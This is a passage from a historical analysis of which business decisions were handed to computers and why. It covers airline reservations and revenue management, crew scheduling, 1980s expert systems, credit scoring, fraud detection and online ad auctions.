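A model may therefore have more authority over a beginner's savings than over a professional's portfolio. That fits the stakes-first principle if stakes are measured by the amount of money in each account. It also fits the cost-benefit model, because a fund bears its own losses but Robinhood doesn't bear its customers' losses. Robinhood says that acting on an agent's suggestions is like acting on a friend's, though Roberts finds the legal liability unclear. Because customers choose among a few models, a shared flaw could also send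 many small accounts into the same trade.

People have sometimes kept the final decision even where AI models save labour. Wallstreetcn's profile of an "AI-era hedge fund" describes Bracket22, whose founder, Brian Kelly, works with four AI agents and no human staff. Kelly estimates that the agents cost $30,000–40,000 a year, compared with about $5 million for running a previous fund. Kelly still makes every final investment decision, even though Bracket22 trades only Kelly's own money and has no clients who could object to a bad one.

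## Company reports: airline seats, crews and deliveries

Airlines handed three kinds of decision to computers at different times. In the early 1960s computers began to confirm bookings. By the 1980s they were also working out how many cheap tickets to sell on each flight. Automating the reassignment of crews after a storm took much longer, and in December 2022 one large American airline was still doing part of it with pencil and paper. Because the same industry faced all three decisions, differences in wages or attitudes to technology explain less than they would in a comparison between industries. Most of the evidence comes from the airlines, some of it from prize-winning papers.

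### Booking a seat

American Airlines began using machines to help with reservations in 1946, according to the Computer History Museum's *Mainframes in Daily Life*. But a booking could still take 90 minutes until SABRE, the system American built with IBM, cut the time to seconds, according to the trade magazine Airways. *American Airlines*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, traces SABRE to a conversation on a flight in 1953 between the airline's president and Blair Smith, an IBM salesman. IBM adapted the design from SAGE, the air defence network, which was already using computers to track possible bombers. Smith later called SAGE "the only precedent we had", according to IBM.

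SABRE was fully operational by 1964 and handled 84,000 telephone transactions a day. Sabre, which later became a separate company, says development took 400 person-years of work and almost $40 million. Over ten years at that volume, the development cost comes to about 13 cents a transaction. An airline with a hundredth of the traffic would have paid about $13 a transaction for the same system.

The computer simply compared the seats already sold with a limit and accepted or refused the booking. A mistake affected one passenger or one seat and was usually discovered by departure. Seat booking combined low stakes, high volume and written rules, each of which would predict early automation, so this case does little to show which of them mattered.

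Airlines sold more seats than they had because some passengers never turned up, and people kept control of the limit on these extra bookings. Holm (1995) explains in *Airline Overbooking Performance Measurement* that in the 1950s the airlines based the number of extra bookings on recent no-shows and the judgement of reservation office supervisors.

Sabre's company history dates the system to a year before any other airline had automated its reservations. The Computer History Museum's *SABRE, American Airlines' computerized reservation system* calls it influential but not the first.

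### The order of flights on the screen

Airlines later put their terminals in travel agencies, where a program decided which flights to list first. This use was advisory, because the agent could choose any flight on the list. But agents were more likely to book flights near the top, and the airlines that owned the systems put their own flights there. According to GAO testimony, this brought those airlines extra ticket sales. In 1986 American's system, SABRE, had 42% of the market for reservation systems, while American had 14.5% of the airline market, so many of the bookings made through SABRE were for American's rivals.

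The harm from one biased list was small, perhaps a worse connection or a slightly higher fare. It was also hard to detect, because a passenger who never heard of the better flight had no reason to complain. Rival airlines noticed the combined effect of many such lists. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, adopted rules against biased displays in August 1984, effective that November. United Airlines challenged the rules, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld them in 1985.

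The Department of Justice later judged that the rules against bias had worked without serious side effects. It recommended keeping them, expecting the bias to return otherwise. The Transportation Department nevertheless deregulated the systems in 2004, according to the Federal Register.

In terms of the cost-benefit model, others bore the losses, so American had no financial reason to correct a list that sent it passengers.

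### Which fares to sell

In April 1977 American launched Super Saver fares to fill seats that would otherwise fly empty. Holidaymakers tend to book early and business travellers late, so an airline that sells too many cheap tickets has no room left for passengers who would have paid more. Ken Littlewood of BOAC had published a rule for this problem in 1972. The airline should keep a seat for the high fare as long as

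high fare × chance of selling the seat at that fare > low fare

If the fares are $400 and $150, the airline should hold back a seat when it has a better than 37.5% chance of selling it for $400. If demand at $400 is normally distributed, with an average of 50 passengers and a standard deviation of 15, the cut-off is 0.32 standard deviations above the average. The airline should therefore hold back 50 + 0.32 × 15, or about 55 seats.

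| Seat held back | Chance of selling it at $400 | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 40th | 76% | $303 |
| 50th | 51% | $205 |
| 55th | 38% | $153 |
| 56th | 36% | $143 |
| 60th | 26% | $105 |

On a 150-seat aircraft, the airline would therefore sell at most 95 cheap tickets. It loses $150 if it holds back a seat that nobody buys, and $250 if it sells a seat cheaply and later turns away a $400 passenger. The stakes per decision are low, but an airline that runs 2,000 flights a day and sells tickets 300 days ahead has to set limits for 600,000 flights. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, finds that airlines mostly use fairly simple rules, although researchers have published more elaborate ones since 1971.

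Connecting passengers complicate the calculation because they take a seat on more than one flight. *Position* (2026), a paper on running large language models, uses American's solution as a precedent. A planning model estimated in advance how much one more seat on each flight would be worth, so the airline didn't have to solve the model again for every booking. The airline should accept a $300 fare for two connecting flights if the seats are worth $180 and $90, a total of $270, but refuse it if they are worth $200 and $120, a total of $320.

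*Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) describes how the airline divided the problem of deciding what to sell into three parts: overbooking, discount allocation and traffic management, which covers connecting passengers. The airline then combined the results into final limits on what it would sell. The practice became known as yield management and is now usually called revenue management.

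Overbooking also left some passengers with a reservation but no seat. In 1961 the Civil Aeronautics Board made airlines pay them up to half the ticket price, with a maximum of $40. It let the scheme lapse after 1963 but later brought it back, raised the payments in 1978 and required airlines to ask for volunteers first. Many passengers were happy to wait in return for a small payment. The rules moved part of the loss back to the airline, so a program that maximised the airline's revenue also had to account for passengers left without seats.

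### When analysts overruled the program

Airlines let revenue analysts change the limits that the program set. An analyst might know about a sports event or a disaster that the program did not take into account. Holm examined about 1,750 fully booked flights and found that analysts had changed the overbooking limit on about 70% of them. Of those changes, 64% moved the limit by less than 2.5%, or about three seats on a typical aircraft.

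On balance, the analysts' changes lost money. Holm calculated that the flights would have earned 94.14% of their maximum possible revenue under the program's own limits. With the changes, they earned 93.81%. For a flight that could earn $30,000, the difference is about $100, not counting the analysts' pay.

This is better evidence than most company figures because it compares people and a machine on the same flights. But Holm had to estimate what each flight would have earned under the program's limit, and the sample covers only flights that filled up. Some of the changes were improvements, worth 0.54% of possible revenue, but the mistakes outweighed them. Holm recommended allowing overrides only when the program's limit looked unreasonable.

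The airline therefore let people keep an override that reduced its revenue. It probably did not know the override had this effect, since airlines had only recently begun to measure how well overbooking worked.

### Where the $1.4 billion came from

*Yield Management at American Airlines* puts the system's benefit at $1.4 billion over three years and predicts more than $500 million a year after that. The paper won the 1991 Franz Edelman Award, a prize for operations research. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture quotes Robert Crandall, who ran the airline, calling revenue management the most important technical development in transport management since deregulation.

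Holm explains that, to estimate the part that came from overbooking, American compared its actual revenue with two imaginary cases. In the "no control" case, it accepted bookings only up to the number of seats. In the "perfect control" case, every seat was full and nobody with a reservation was left behind. For 1990 the gap between the two cases was $250 million, and American estimated that it had captured $225 million of that.

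Measuring the gain against "no control" overstates the new system's contribution. Airlines had been overbooking since the 1950s, so the realistic alternative was an older method of overbooking. American estimated that without overbooking, 15% of seats on sold-out flights would go empty. It had cut this to 7% by 1980, and a new model reduced it to 3% by 1990. If revenue rose in proportion to the seats filled, the improvement since 1980 accounts for about $75 million of the $225 million gain, or a third.

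Holm also doubts the "perfect control" case, because it is hard to know which refused requests would have become bookings. American used the system across its network, so there was no comparable group of flights without it.

*Assessing the Impact* (Laage, Frejinger and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a control group matters when an airline tests a change to its revenue system on some routes. The gain may be only 1–3%. Airlines often judge it against the same period a year earlier or a similar market, but ordinary variation between the two can be larger than the gain. Using Air Canada data, the researchers instead predicted revenue on the test routes from revenue on the others. Their predictions were off by about 1% in total, accurate enough to detect a gain of around 2%. The method required large amounts of daily data, and the paper came out nearly 30 years after American published its estimate.

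The claim that the system mattered has some outside support. Donald Burr, who ran the low-cost airline PEOPLExpress, recalled that it was profitable from its first day until American introduced its Ultimate Super Saver fares, and then began losing $50 million a month. Burr had no reason to flatter American, though he may have preferred to blame a competitor's computer rather than his own management. If his account is right, some of American's gain came at another airline's expense.

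Company reports like American's are useful for learning how a system worked and how many decisions it handled. They are weaker evidence of its benefits, partly because companies choose which projects to publish.

### Planning crews weeks ahead

A pairing is a sequence of flights that takes a crew away from its home base and back again. Given a list of possible pairings, the airline wants the cheapest selection that covers every flight exactly once. Mathematicians call this a set-partitioning problem. If cⱼ is the cost of pairing j, and xⱼ is 1 if the airline uses that pairing and 0 if it does not, the task is to

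minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

while making sure that, for each flight, the x values of the pairings that include it add up to 1.

Here is an invented example with three round trips from Dallas:

| Pairing | Round trips covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | Denver and Tulsa | $5,000 |
| B | Denver | $4,000 |
| C | Tulsa and Chicago | $6,000 |
| D | Chicago, with a night in a hotel | $9,000 |

Pairings B and C together cover every trip for $10,000. Pairing A is the cheapest per trip, but a planner who picks it must also use D to cover Chicago, which brings the total to $14,000. A person can find the cheaper selection when there are four pairings, but with 100 there are more than 10³⁰ possible selections.

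An American Airlines researcher presented a method for crew pairing in 1961, while the company was still building SABRE. Crew pairing became a key area for the airline's operations researchers only in the late 1980s. Their program, TRIP, started with a set of pairings and improved it by solving a series of smaller problems. INFORMS reports that improvements to TRIP saved more than $20 million a year, though it doesn't say what American compared the new schedules with. Planners had long been able to write down the costs and rules, so the delay suggests that written rules are not enough to automate a decision when the calculation is too large.

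Around the same time, American built a program to decide, on the day of travel, which of its flights should use the available landing slots when an airport could take fewer arrivals than usual. Its designers made it easy for dispatchers to change the answer. At San Francisco, arrival dependability rose from 40% to 84%, and managers valued the improvement at $17 million in revenue. Computers therefore took on some same-day work early.

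Planning ahead suits a computer better than recovering from a disruption. A planning program has the timetable, can run for hours, and produces a schedule that people can check before the airline uses it. After a storm, a program needs information on where every crew is, how long each has worked, and which flights will leave. If speed explained the order of automation, recovery would have come first, because it leaves people the least time. The stakes-first principle fits the actual order, since a poor plan wastes money while a failed recovery strands passengers. An explanation based on data quality also fits, and Southwest Airlines' operational collapse in 2022 shows why data quality may matter more than stakes.

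### Southwest, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott reached Southwest's network on 21 December. Over the next two days the airline cancelled almost all its flights at Denver and at Chicago Midway, where a quarter of its crews were based. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, explained in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, testimony to a US Senate committee, that crews usually worked for three days at a time, so a crew stuck in Denver also missed its later flights elsewhere.

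Southwest had one program to rearrange aircraft and passengers and another, SkySolver, to reassign crews. Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union, told the same hearing that the aircraft program took little account of crews, so the two could produce conflicting plans.

SkySolver kept running throughout, but flights changed faster than the crew schedulers could update the records. Without current records, the program could not reassign anyone. Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* reports Watterson's explanation that the software was very good at changing future schedules but could not record changes that had already happened.

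Invented figures can show why the problem outlasted the storm. Suppose schedulers can record 200 changes an hour and the storm creates 300. After ten hours, 1,000 changes are waiting. If new changes then fall to 150 an hour, clearing the backlog takes another 20 hours, and assigning crews from outdated records in the meantime creates more changes.

Southwest cancelled 16,700 flights between 21 and 31 December, more than 13,000 of them between the 24th and the 29th, after the storm had passed. The union counted 1,000 to 2,500 pilots a day travelling as passengers instead of flying planes. Schedulers matched crews to aircraft by hand. On 26 December the airline decided to cancel about two-thirds of its flights for three days, which gave it time to reposition crews and aircraft. It resumed a normal schedule on the 30th.

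Managers and pilots disagree about the cause. Murray blamed years of underinvestment, citing a similar failure in October 2021 that had cost $75 million. The union bargains with Southwest, so it had a reason to blame the managers, but Watterson also acknowledged the gap in the software. In its own review, Southwest Airlines (2023) listed poor winter equipment, bad communication between teams, and manual processes that could not keep up. Other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without such trouble, according to Murray, so the software alone is unlikely to explain the collapse.

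The collapse cost Southwest about $800 million. The government also imposed a $140 million penalty for slow refunds and poor customer service, most of which the airline could meet by compensating passengers. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) later cancelled the last $11 million due to the Treasury, because Southwest had spent $112.4 million on its operations centre, including programs to help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. In the first nine months of 2025 Southwest ranked third of ten large US airlines for both punctuality and completing flights, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The department credits the investment, but Southwest had spent more than $1 billion on its operations altogether, so it's unclear from the rankings how much the recovery programs contributed.

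After the collapse, Southwest automated more. Its software supplier wrote an update to work through backlogs of broken crew schedules, so that schedulers would have less to do by hand. Higher stakes had become a reason to automate, because people had been too slow at repairing the schedules.

### Stock, parcels and delivery routes

Stock reordering resembles the airlines' choice of how many seats to hold back. A shop that sells 20 tins a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and waits four days for a delivery will sell 80 tins on average during the wait. To have a 95% chance of not running out, it should reorder when about 96 are left. Errors cost the shop little money, and it can often correct them with the next order. The calculation is also simple and done often, so stock control fits nearly every explanation of early automation.

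*Amazon Locker Capacity Management* (2023) applies the airlines' methods to parcel lockers, where a parcel that could have waited may take space that an urgent one needs. It also describes a system at Hub Group, a rail freight company, that supports decisions about where to send containers.

Delivery routes are harder to calculate. The number of possible orders for a driver's 120 stops has 199 digits. In the 2010s the parcel company UPS introduced a program called ORION to choose the order, and UPS says it saves about 100 million miles a year. Drivers could still depart from the route, which made sense because they might know things the program did not, such as when a shop closes for lunch.

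Amazon's retail managers lost more of their control. During the 2010s, a programme called Hands off the Wheel moved much of the company's forecasting and purchasing from these managers to software. Former employees say they could overrule the software at first but later came under pressure to leave it alone. A purchasing manager may know as much about a product as a driver knows about a street, but Amazon could compare the manager's forecast with actual sales within weeks. Holm's study suggests that such a comparison might show people intervening often, usually by a little, and losing slightly more than they gain.

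## Follow-up surveys: which 1980s expert systems were used

Airlines could base their seat limits on records of past bookings. Other decisions, such as which drug to give for an infection or which parts a computer needs, depended on know-how that specialists had rarely written down. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from such specialists to individual cases. Three invented rules for card payments show how one works:

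1. If a charge is more than five times the customer's usual purchase, it is unusual.
2. If a charge is unusual and the customer recently bought a ticket to the city it comes from, approve it.
3. If a charge is unusual and there is no such ticket, refer it to a person.

Suppose a hotel in Lisbon charges $900 to a customer who usually spends about $100 at a time. The charge is unusual under rule 1. The program then finds a recent ticket to Lisbon and approves the charge under rule 2. Many expert systems could also list the rules they had used, so a specialist could check the reasoning.

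In the 1980s, organisations tried expert systems on tasks as different as repairing soup cookers and treating infections. If low stakes determined which systems organisations gave authority to, programs for harmless decisions should have acted alone, while those for dangerous decisions should only have advised.

### What became of the systems in a 1987 catalogue

Most early reports came from people who had just launched a system. *Expert systems*, a review from the period, mentions a Californian bank that began using a fraud-detection system in April 1988 and soon reported saving $144,000 in one weekend. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found 440 systems in use, but it counted them from publications, so it could include systems that companies had since dropped.

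In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) took commercial systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987 and traced them by telephone to find out what had happened to them. Between 1987 and 1992, most fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. If the 440 published systems lasted no better, only about 150 would have survived five years.

Most of the abandoned systems had not failed technically or economically. They were abandoned because users didn't accept them, the developers left, nobody managed the move from development to maintenance, or the organisation's priorities changed. Gill did not identify harm from wrong decisions as a main cause. Stakes could still have mattered earlier, when organisations chose which systems to build and how much authority to give them.

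Gill (1996) later analysed systems from the same period in *Expert Systems Usage* and found that long-term use was related to how a system changed the user's job. The results agreed with earlier research on job design, which suggests that people prefer work that is less routine and gives them more control. That preference would favour programs that take over routine cases and leave the user in charge of the rest, whatever the stakes.

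Gill's survival rate is probably too high for expert systems as a whole, because a catalogue of commercial applications would miss many projects that failed early. Secrecy may have biased the rate downward by keeping some of the best systems out of the catalogue. In *Expert systems in UK business*, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that companies became more secretive as a project came closer to giving them a competitive advantage. People inside the organisations gave the reasons for abandonment, and they may have found it easier to blame a reorganisation than their own program.

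Expert systems sometimes fell out of use for reasons other than poor performance. In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) followed eight systems that Nokia's research centre had developed between 1986 and 1990. One had configured several hundred telephone exchanges, but Nokia stopped using it because fixed-line exchanges had become less important to the business.

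Other programs stayed in use after their automated decision-making was dropped. A Nokia tool for designing radio circuits included rules from experienced engineers, but these rules proved too hard to keep up to date. The graphical interface was the part still in use more than a decade later. Counting this tool as a survivor would overstate how much decision-making was automated.

### How much use there was

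The London consultancy Butler Cox surveyed its members for *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a report from the same year as Gill's catalogue. Of the 104 members who answered, 13% had a working expert system and 62% had one in development or on trial. Ten years later, *The use of expert systems in business transformation* (Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney, 1997) surveyed British organisations and found that they used expert systems very little, and often in routine roles. Routine decisions tend to be frequent, easy to describe and fairly harmless, so any of these traits could explain the finding.

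d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins are more helpful on motives. They visited companies likely to have interesting experience and left out banks, which they thought were not ready to talk, so their sample was deliberately unrepresentative. Most working systems were simple, and projects tended to wither when the manager who backed them moved to another job. If specialists could not easily put their know-how into words, the builders avoided the project, because there were always simpler tasks to choose from. This is direct support for the explanation based on written rules.

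Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) gave builders similar advice in *Expert Systems*. They recommended fairly routine tasks that would take an expert an hour or two, with plenty of test cases and a specialist willing to help. The solution also had to be valuable enough to justify years of work. Their criteria for choosing a problem do not include the harm a wrong answer might do.

Surveys of builders are weak evidence because builders are judging their own work. *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* (1993) asked 74 knowledge engineers, the people who turn specialists' know-how into rules, about their motives, the benefits and the conditions for success. They knew the systems well, but the examples came from systems their organisations were still using.

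### Who had the last word

Six systems show how authority varied. DMG is a Nokia system for finding faults in radio equipment at the factory.

| System and decision | Harm from an error | How soon an error shows | Volume | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCON: which parts a computer order needs | Late delivery, extra parts | At assembly or installation | High | Apparently the program on routine orders |
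| Authorizer's Assistant: whether to approve a doubtful card charge | An unpaid bill or an offended customer | Often by the next bill | Very high | The program on some charges, staff on the rest |
| DMG: what is wrong with a radio link | A wasted repair | At the next test | Fairly high | Factory staff, who probably followed the program |
| Dipmeter Advisor: how the rock around a borehole is tilted | A misjudged oil well | After more drilling, if ever | Lower | A specialist analyst |
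| PUFF: what a lung test means | A missed or mistaken diagnosis | Sometimes weeks later | Moderate | The doctor who signed the report |
| MYCIN: which drugs to give for an infection | Possibly a death | Within days, but the cause may be unclear | Low | A doctor |

Digital Equipment Corporation began work on XCON with Carnegie Mellon University in 1978, after three failed attempts to automate order configuration with ordinary programming. A typical VAX computer had about 90 components, and a missing one could delay an installation. These delays cost the company money because customers paid only once the machine worked.

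The XCON prototype had about 750 rules in 1980. It made so many mistakes that the company almost cancelled the project three times. Staff then sorted every reported problem by cause and assigned each kind to a specific person to fix. By 1986 XCON had about 3,500 rules and configured more than 97% of orders for VAX-11 computers. The company kept its technical editors, who could then concentrate on the more interesting problems. Bobrow and colleagues don't say whether the editors also approved the routine configurations.

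XCON's decisions were low-stakes, frequent and easy to check, so its success fits almost every explanation. The American Express case is a better test because the company varied how much authority a program had over the same kind of decision.

American Express's ordinary software already handled most card charges. The Authorizer's Assistant, which went into production in late 1988, handled the small share that would otherwise have needed a person. It settled some of these charges itself and sent the others to staff with a recommendation (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, *The Credit Assistant*, 1992). A related system, the Credit Assistant, reviewed accounts that statistical models had flagged as risky. It could recommend anything from another look in a few weeks to cancelling the card. When volumes were unexpectedly high, managers could let it resolve certain cases without a person.

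Each of those cases carried the same stakes on busy and quiet days, so volume explains the change in authority better than stakes do. Stakes may still have influenced which cases managers included. The arrangement resembles the automatic mode of the Aegis ships, except that American Express was concerned about backlogs rather than missiles.

Labour savings were large too. According to *AI at AmEx*, in Dr. Dobb's, the Authorizer's Assistant did the work of 700 authorisers. The president of its supplier told Hernandez (2001, *American Express Authorizer's Assistant*) that only five people maintained it. Both figures probably make the system look better than it was, but even a tenth of the claimed saving would have paid for a much larger maintenance team. The system was still running in 2001, long after the publicity had stopped.

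### Specialists and other users

Schlumberger, an oil services company, built the Dipmeter Advisor to help analysts interpret measurements from boreholes. The program stayed advisory even though its mistakes would mainly cost money. The interface took up 42% of the program, while the rules and the software that applied them took up about 30%. The analyst was meant to explore the data and judge the program's interpretation. The builders discovered late that the expert who supplied the first rules worked very differently from many others in the field. Without an agreed method, it would have been hard to tell whether the program was right.

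British Gas used an expert system to predict corrosion in gas wells. It cut a half-day task to a few minutes, but the company did not give it to the engineers who designed the wells. The corrosion expert ran it instead, because he understood its limits, and he added his own judgement before passing on the answer.

Nurminen and colleagues noticed that specialists wanted to understand and adjust a program's answers, while other users relied on them "more or less blindly". One of their examples is MATIAS, which helped staff at a Finnish bank decide on farm loans. The regulations were complicated but mostly written down already, and the builders turned them into a few thousand rules. Branch staff who didn't know the regulations had no basis for questioning the result.

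Another of the eight systems could schedule a project automatically, but its users mostly arranged the tasks by hand because that gave them more flexibility. A bad schedule can usually be changed the next day, while a farmer wrongly refused a loan could lose a season. So people deferred more to the loan program, even though its stakes were higher. Written rules and the user's lack of expertise explain this better than low stakes do.

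The evidence has limits because Nurminen and colleagues helped develop the systems and chose eight that had long been in use. They also don't report how often bank staff rejected a recommendation. Even so, MATIAS may in practice have made many of the decisions it was officially only helping staff make.

### Why medical systems stayed advisory

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to identify infections and recommend drugs. Specialists rated its recommendations well in tests, but doctors never used it on hospital wards. PUFF used similar methods to interpret lung tests, and a hospital in San Francisco adopted it for routine work. PUFF drafted the report, and a doctor then reviewed and signed it.

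High stakes and legal liability can explain why a doctor kept the final decision in both cases. They don't easily explain why MYCIN went unused even as an adviser, since a doctor who takes advice is still responsible for the treatment. Liability was also a concern outside medicine. Nurminen and colleagues list recognising a system's legal implications among the important issues in Gill's study, which covered commercial systems generally.

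How well each system fitted into the working day probably mattered more for its use. PUFF used measurements the laboratory had already made and produced a document the laboratory already needed. MYCIN required a doctor to stop and answer a long series of typed questions. Another Stanford system, ONCOCIN, helped doctors to manage cancer treatment, and its designers made the screen look like the paper form used on the ward. Bobrow and colleagues report that this helped considerably in getting doctors to accept it. Doctors were therefore willing to use a convenient adviser even for cancer treatment, where the stakes are high.

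Comparing MYCIN with PUFF doesn't isolate a single cause, because choosing drugs for a serious infection is also more dangerous and more urgent than interpreting a lung test. Some doctors may have disliked the idea of a machine making diagnoses.

Upkeep was another obstacle. *Advanced Information Systems* explains that MYCIN's rules were difficult to set up, and that it was hard to find the rule responsible when a doctor suspected a mistake. The researchers added a second program, TEIRESIAS, to explain MYCIN's decisions and help doctors correct the rules. XCON was also expensive to maintain, but its owner could spread the cost over many orders. A hospital treats far fewer serious infections. Unless hospitals shared a medical system, the cost of upkeep could have kept it out of use even if its advice was good and the law was no obstacle.

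### Automated decisions in business by 2005

Businesses took longer to automate their decisions than 1980s publicity suggested. *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* (Davenport and Harris, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2005) describes decades of unfulfilled predictions. Doctors had shown little interest in automated diagnosis, and companies had found it harder than expected to extract specialists' knowledge and keep it current. Managers had instead tried decision-support tools, which analysed data but left the decision to a person. Those tools usually needed skilled users, and carrying out the decision often meant switching to another program.

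Davenport and Harris found that by 2005 automated decisions were finally spreading through a variety of industries. Airlines were using them to set prices, and Davenport and Harris had also studied them in consumer lending and insurance. A refused loan can seriously harm the applicant, so low stakes don't explain well why lending was automated, unless one counts only the lender's loss. But lenders and insurers make many similar decisions under written policies, and they already keep the relevant information on computers.

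Poor connections between programs may explain some of the delay. Nurminen and colleagues found that an expert system was usually useful only as part of a larger system, and they cite earlier research in which users resented retyping data into a separate program. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a newsletter's admittedly unscientific estimate, dates the move of expert systems onto companies' main computers to 1989. Once the program that made a decision could read and update the customer's record, a company no longer needed a clerk to transfer information between the two.

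## Outcome data: does feedback explain what machine learning took over?

Builders of expert systems needed specialists to put their know-how into rules, and many specialists couldn't. With machine learning, programmers instead give a computer many past cases with their results, and it finds which features predict the result. *What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) links this change to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. For example, someone who can't explain how they recognise a face can still label 10,000 photographs for a computer to learn from.

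If machines no longer need written rules, which decisions they take over first may depend mostly on recorded results. On this feedback hypothesis, machine learning took over decisions whose results arrive often, soon and clearly marked right or wrong, however much harm a mistake could do. Both this hypothesis and the stakes-first principle predict that spam filtering would be automated early. Unlike the stakes-first principle, the feedback hypothesis also predicts that machines will take over dangerous decisions early if there are good records of the results, and that people will keep making harmless decisions if there are no records.

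### How many cases it takes

Suppose a system makes mistakes in 1.2% of cases and a new version makes them in 1.0%. A trial should have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, each version needs about this many cases:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Each version needs about 43,000 cases, or 86,000 in all. An advertising system that shows 10,000 ads a minute reaches that total in nine minutes. A lender that makes 20,000 loans a year needs more than four years, and then has to wait to see who repays.

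Bigger improvements are much easier to detect. Detecting a cut in the error rate from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300 cases per version, which the lender handles in three months. Slow feedback therefore hinders a first, crude model less than it hinders the many small refinements that follow.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but loans often aren't. Rona-Tas points out in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, a critical history of credit scoring, that when a factory closes, its workers and the local shopkeepers may all stop repaying their loans at once. Wall (2018), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, expected the real test of machine learning in consumer lending to come only with the next recession. A lender could have 43,000 results from good years and still know little about bad ones. Spam filters are better placed because, as Brynjolfsson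 and Mitchell note, new emails arrive quickly compared with the rate at which spammers change their methods.

### Lending had the data decades early

In 1941 David Durand, of the National Bureau of Economic Research, used a statistical test to compare good loans with bad ones. The arithmetic was laborious without computers, and banks showed very little interest. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company to sell credit scoring. Two years later they wrote to the 50 biggest American lenders, and one replied.

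Credit scoring adds up points for an applicant's characteristics, with weights estimated from earlier borrowers. The lender accepts everyone above a cut-off. Large retail chains adopted it first, in the 1960s. They already had customer records because they had computerised their stock and billing, and shoppers who wanted to buy on credit often wouldn't wait days for an answer. Credit bureaus, which collect borrowers' histories, mostly used paper files until the mid-1960s. Wall dates the first automation of a big-city bureau to Los Angeles in 1965.

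Banks resisted scoring for longer. At congressional hearings in 1974, an industry representative objected that formal criteria would take away lenders' freedom to choose their borrowers. Scoring spread quickly after the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of that year, especially for credit cards, whose small loans were unprofitable if a clerk had to investigate each applicant. Federal rules also protected banks from discrimination suits if their scoring was statistically sound. Scoring spread to home loans after 1995, when the mortgage company Freddie Mac recommended it to its partner lenders.

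As credit scoring spread, banks could replace skilled loan officers with lower-paid staff who entered data. Managers still chose the cut-off score, which decided thousands of applications at once.

Feedback can't explain the dates by itself, because lenders had repayment records throughout the three decades between Durand's study and wide use. During that time, computers became cheaper, card lending grew and the new law came in. The order from shop credit to cards to mortgages fits the feedback explanation, since a mortgage borrower can take years to default. It also fits the stakes-first principle if stakes mean the size of the loan. The fit is less certain if stakes mean the bank's own loss, because a bank can sell the house of a borrower who defaults. Rona-Tas finds it unclear why mortgage lenders needed scoring at all.

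Lenders also made little use of feedback to check whether scoring was more accurate than human judgement. Sellers promoted it mainly on that basis, yet a 1979 article often cited for the claim stated that no study comparing the two had been reported. A few studies found that when loan officers accepted applicants the model had rejected, these decisions tended to be mistakes. Rona-Tas doubts this test because it ignores applicants whom an officer refused and the model would have accepted. It also compares borrowers from below the cut-off with the average borrower, when the fair comparison is with those just above it. Lenders handed over the decision without a good estimate of d, the difference between machine and human error rates in the cost-benefit model.

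A failed product gives the feedback hypothesis better support. Fair and Isaac's company helped Avon choose saleswomen and the American tax authority choose whom to audit. It also tried to help universities choose students, but a former salesperson recalls that this failed because "they could not come up with a performance definition". Sales and unpaid taxes can be counted, but a university would first have to decide whether a good student is one who gets high marks, finishes the degree or does well afterwards. One salesperson's memory is weak evidence. Still, it is hard to see how low stakes would explain the failure, since being refused a loan can hurt an applicant about as much as being refused a university place.

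The available data also affected what the models predicted. Banks wanted profitable customers, but most used models to predict default, partly because few could calculate the profit on each account. About two in five American cardholders paid off their balance every month, which made them unlikely to default but also less profitable.

### Card fraud and advertising

A card issuer usually learns about a fraudulent charge within weeks, when the cardholder disputes it. The rules in American Express's Authorizer's Assistant came from experts, but a model can learn from the disputes. In 1992, HNC Software began selling Falcon, which used a neural network trained on past transactions. An issuer could send suspicious charges to an analyst, who telephoned the cardholder, or have the computer decline them at once. Wall reports that by 2018 banks had long used machine learning against credit fraud.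 Brynjolfsson and Mitchell list fraud detection among the tasks at which a machine-learning program can outperform the best people.

Fraud screening had good feedback and moderate stakes. The need for speed explains its automation equally well, because no analyst can examine every charge while the customer waits at the till.

In advertising, nearly every explanation applies at once. When banner ads appeared on the web in 1994, salespeople sold them at a price per thousand views, much as magazines sold pages. In 1998 the search company GoTo.com let advertisers bid for places in its results and pay for each click. From 2002 Google ranked ads by the bid multiplied by the expected click rate:

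| Advertiser | Bid per click | Expected click rate | Revenue per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | 1% | $20 |
| B | $1 | 3% | $30 |

In this invented example, B gets the better place although A bids twice as much. Which ad people see therefore depends partly on the computer's prediction of who will click, and the computer has a result to learn from within seconds.

Real-time bidding, which Google's exchange adopted in 2009, extended the auction to individual page views. While a page loads, the exchange sends a description of the ad space and the visitor to advertisers' programs, the programs return bids, and the winner's ad appears, usually within about a tenth of a second. People had designed the auction to run that fast, as in share trading, so speed may be as much a result of the automation as a cause of it. Advertisers' staff continued to set budgets and targets, but handed more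 of the bidding to software over the following years.

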